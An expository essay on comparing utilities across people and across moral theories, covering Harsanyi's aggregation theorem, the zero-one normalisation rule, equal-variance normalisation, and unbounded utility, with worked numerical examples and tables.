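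Suppose everyone's gamble utility is the square root of their wellbeing. One outcome gives two people wellbeing of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has more total wellbeing (100 against 72), but the second has more total gamble utility (12 against 10), so someone who adds gamble utilities prefers the second.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that utilitarians writing before decision theory did not use words such as "wellbeing" to refer to one precise numerical scale. Harsanyi could therefore choose the gamble scale and ask whether utilitarianism is true on that reading. This reply is less convincing to someone who believes that we can compare differences in wellbeing directly, since f would then be a rival scale with a clear meaning.

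Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start from that rival scale. They imagine a utilitarian who already ranks sure outcomes by total wellbeing, and suppose that she can extend this ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Let z₁ and z₂ be the wellbeing of two people. The overall utility of a sure outcome depends only on the total, but by Harsanyi's theorem it is also a sum of individual gamble utilities:

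h(z₁ + z₂) = h₁(z₁) + h₂(z₂)

If we move one unit of wellbeing from the first person to the second, the left-hand side stays the same, so the second person must gain exactly as much gamble utility as the first loses. Since this holds at every level, each unit of wellbeing always adds the same gamble utility, and the two scales agree. Fleurbaey and Mongin also need some technical conditions, for instance that people's wellbeing can vary independently.

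So the utilitarian in our example can't accept all of Harsanyi's conditions. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two people gets 100 and which gets 0. Each expects a gamble utility of 5 from the toss and 6 from a sure 36, so both prefer the sure 36. But total wellbeing is 100 whichever way the coin lands, and only 72 if each gets 36, so by the independence axiom the toss should be better overall. If she wants to keep adding up wellbeing, she must either recommend a gamble that both people would refuse or give up expected utility for overall goodness. Dyer and Sarin had reached a similar conclusion: a group that adds up both strengths of preference and gamble utilities must consist of people who are relatively risk neutral, which they called an extremely strong requirement.

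Weymark (2005) grants in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* that a reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse relies on a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he does not accept that the reply rescues Harsanyi's argument.

### Setting everyone's best at 1 and worst at 0

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine each person's unit of utility. Even if utilities derived from gambles measure strength of preference perfectly, doubling all of one person's utilities leaves her preferences unchanged but doubles her weight in the sum. The zero-one rule fixes the units by giving everyone's worst outcome a utility of 0 and everyone's best outcome a utility of 1.

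Most people who discuss the rule treat it as a matter of fairness. According to a summary that Hausman has called accurate, he instead derives it, in *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995), from the theory that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences. On that theory, if two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. Anyone who says that one of them is worse off must be using a different idea of wellbeing.

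Hausman doesn't recommend the zero-one rule. Under it, people who can imagine great bliss count as worse off than people who can't, because their actual lives lie further below their best outcome. He concludes that wellbeing is not preference satisfaction. Weintraub (1996), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his standard for a theory of wellbeing would also count against other plausible theories.

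Hausman limits the rule to bounded preferences. If utility has no upper limit, there is no finite maximum to set at 1. We could create one by ignoring all amounts above some cut-off M, but the comparison would then depend on M. Suppose one woman's utility is u(x) = x and another's is v(x) = √x, where x is the number of units of some good. After normalisation, their utilities are x/M and √x/√M. At x = 1, the second is √M times the first.

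| Cut-off, M | One unit for the first woman | One unit for the second woman | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 10^12 | 10^−12 | 10^−6 | 1,000,000 |

If we have one unit to give away, the rule favours the second woman by a factor of 10 or of a million, depending on a cut-off M that has nothing to do with what either woman wants. As M grows, the ratio grows without limit, and the value the rule assigns to one unit shrinks to zero for both women. The method works better if the two utility functions grow in proportion at large amounts. For example, if the second woman's utility were x + √x, the ratio would approach 2.

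Someone with bounded utility gains the most from a high cut-off. If a third woman's utility is x/(x + 1), one unit still takes her about halfway to the utility of her best outcome when M is a million, so her first unit counts about 500,000 times as much as the first woman's.

### Giving everyone the same variance

Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal is to multiply the strength of each theory's reasons for an option by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. But each theory has its own unit of strength, and the choice may depend entirely on how we match the units.

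In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) consider someone who is almost certain of utilitarianism but gives one chance in a million to a theory that forbids lying for any benefit smaller than saving 10^100 lives. If the two theories agree on the value of a life, that small chance makes lying as bad in expectation as losing 10^94 lives, so she must not lie even to save billions. As in Pascal's mugging, the theory with the largest numbers determines the choice.

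The zero-one rule doesn't help much. In another of their examples, Sophie gives 99 per cent credence to a version of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as wrong on the absolutist theory as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. She then must not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in the absolutist theory is only one in a hundred million.

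MacAskill and colleagues want theories with equal credence to have an "equal say", and they tentatively favour giving every theory the same variance. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To do this, we divide each theory's numbers by their standard deviation, so that larger numbers alone don't give a theory more influence.

Suppose one theory gives half of all options a value of 0 and the other half a value of 1. Its range is 2 standard deviations. Another theory gives one in 10,000 options a value of 1, one in 10,000 a value of −1, and the rest 0. Its range is about 141 standard deviations. The zero-one rule would make the two ranges equal, whereas equal variance makes the second about 71 times as wide. This is why Sophie's absolutist theory, which puts almost every option into one of two groups, has less power under equal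 variance.

One of their arguments represents each theory as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A theory that is indifferent between all options has no say, so they measure a theory's say by its distance from the nearest such theory. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal say means equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to the zero-one rule or to equal average distance from the median, so the argument alone doesn't settle which rule to use. In the post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a collaborator on this work writes that the project failed in a certain sense.

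To calculate a variance, we also need to weight each option. MacAskill and colleagues use as weights the probabilities the decision-maker would give the options before seeing any evidence. If they used her current probabilities, the comparison between theories would change whenever she learned something. To compare people, we would have to use one set of probabilities for everyone.

With suitable probabilities, this method can compare unbounded utilities without a cut-off, but the result depends heavily on the probabilities used. Suppose the number of units follows an exponential distribution, in which larger amounts are steadily less likely. If the average is 1 unit, the standard deviation is 1 for x and about 0.46 for √x, so the first unit counts about 2.2 times as much for the second woman as for the first. If the average is 100 units, it counts about 22 times as much.

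The method fails if the variance is infinite. Suppose that 2^n units have probability 3/4^n, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first woman's expected utility is 3, but each n contributes 2^(2n) × 3/4^n = 3 to the average of her squared utility, so her variance is infinite. The second woman's standard deviation is about 0.55. Dividing the first woman's utilities by an infinite standard deviation gives no usable scale. If we cap the amounts at 2^10 units, her standard deviation is about 4.7, and at 2^1000 it is about 55. A higher cap makes each ordinary gain count for less, and without a cap her gains would count for nothing. Finite expected utility is enough to rank her own gambles, but not to compare her with others in this way.

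### Claiming an unlimited stake

Suppose someone demands priority in a group decision because, she says, her stake in it is unlimited. If she means that her utility is unbounded, her stake in this decision may still be tiny, because its possible outcomes may differ very little in utility for her.

The same preferences can give her almost complete control over the group or almost none, depending on how the group compares people. Suppose that a million other people have utilities between 0 and 1, and the group adds everyone's utilities. A prize worth more than a million utils to her then outweighs the worst possible loss to all the others combined. Philosophers call such a person a "utility monster". Measuring her utility in a different unit changes only how large the prize must be. If the group instead uses the zero-one rule, her ordinary gains count for less and less compared with the others'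 gains as the cut-off rises.

The group may only want to share power fairly, not to measure wellbeing. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests fixing the mean and variance of each member's stated utilities, so that nobody can dominate every decision by stating huge numbers. If a member multiplies all her utilities by a thousand, the group divides them by a thousand.

She could still exaggerate in a subtler way. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted options, and her honest numbers are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. Her favourite is then about 3.4 standard deviations above her worst option. If she instead gives her favourite 1 and everything else 0, it is about 10 standard deviations above all the others. She gives up her influence over the choice among the other 99, but nearly triples her favourite's lead over her worst option. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no method of this kind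 is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one person decide everything.

Even if the group could confirm that her utility is unbounded, it would still have to decide how much an extra dollar or day of life for her counts compared with the same gain for someone else. If she and another member both had unbounded utility, either could have the larger stake in the decision.
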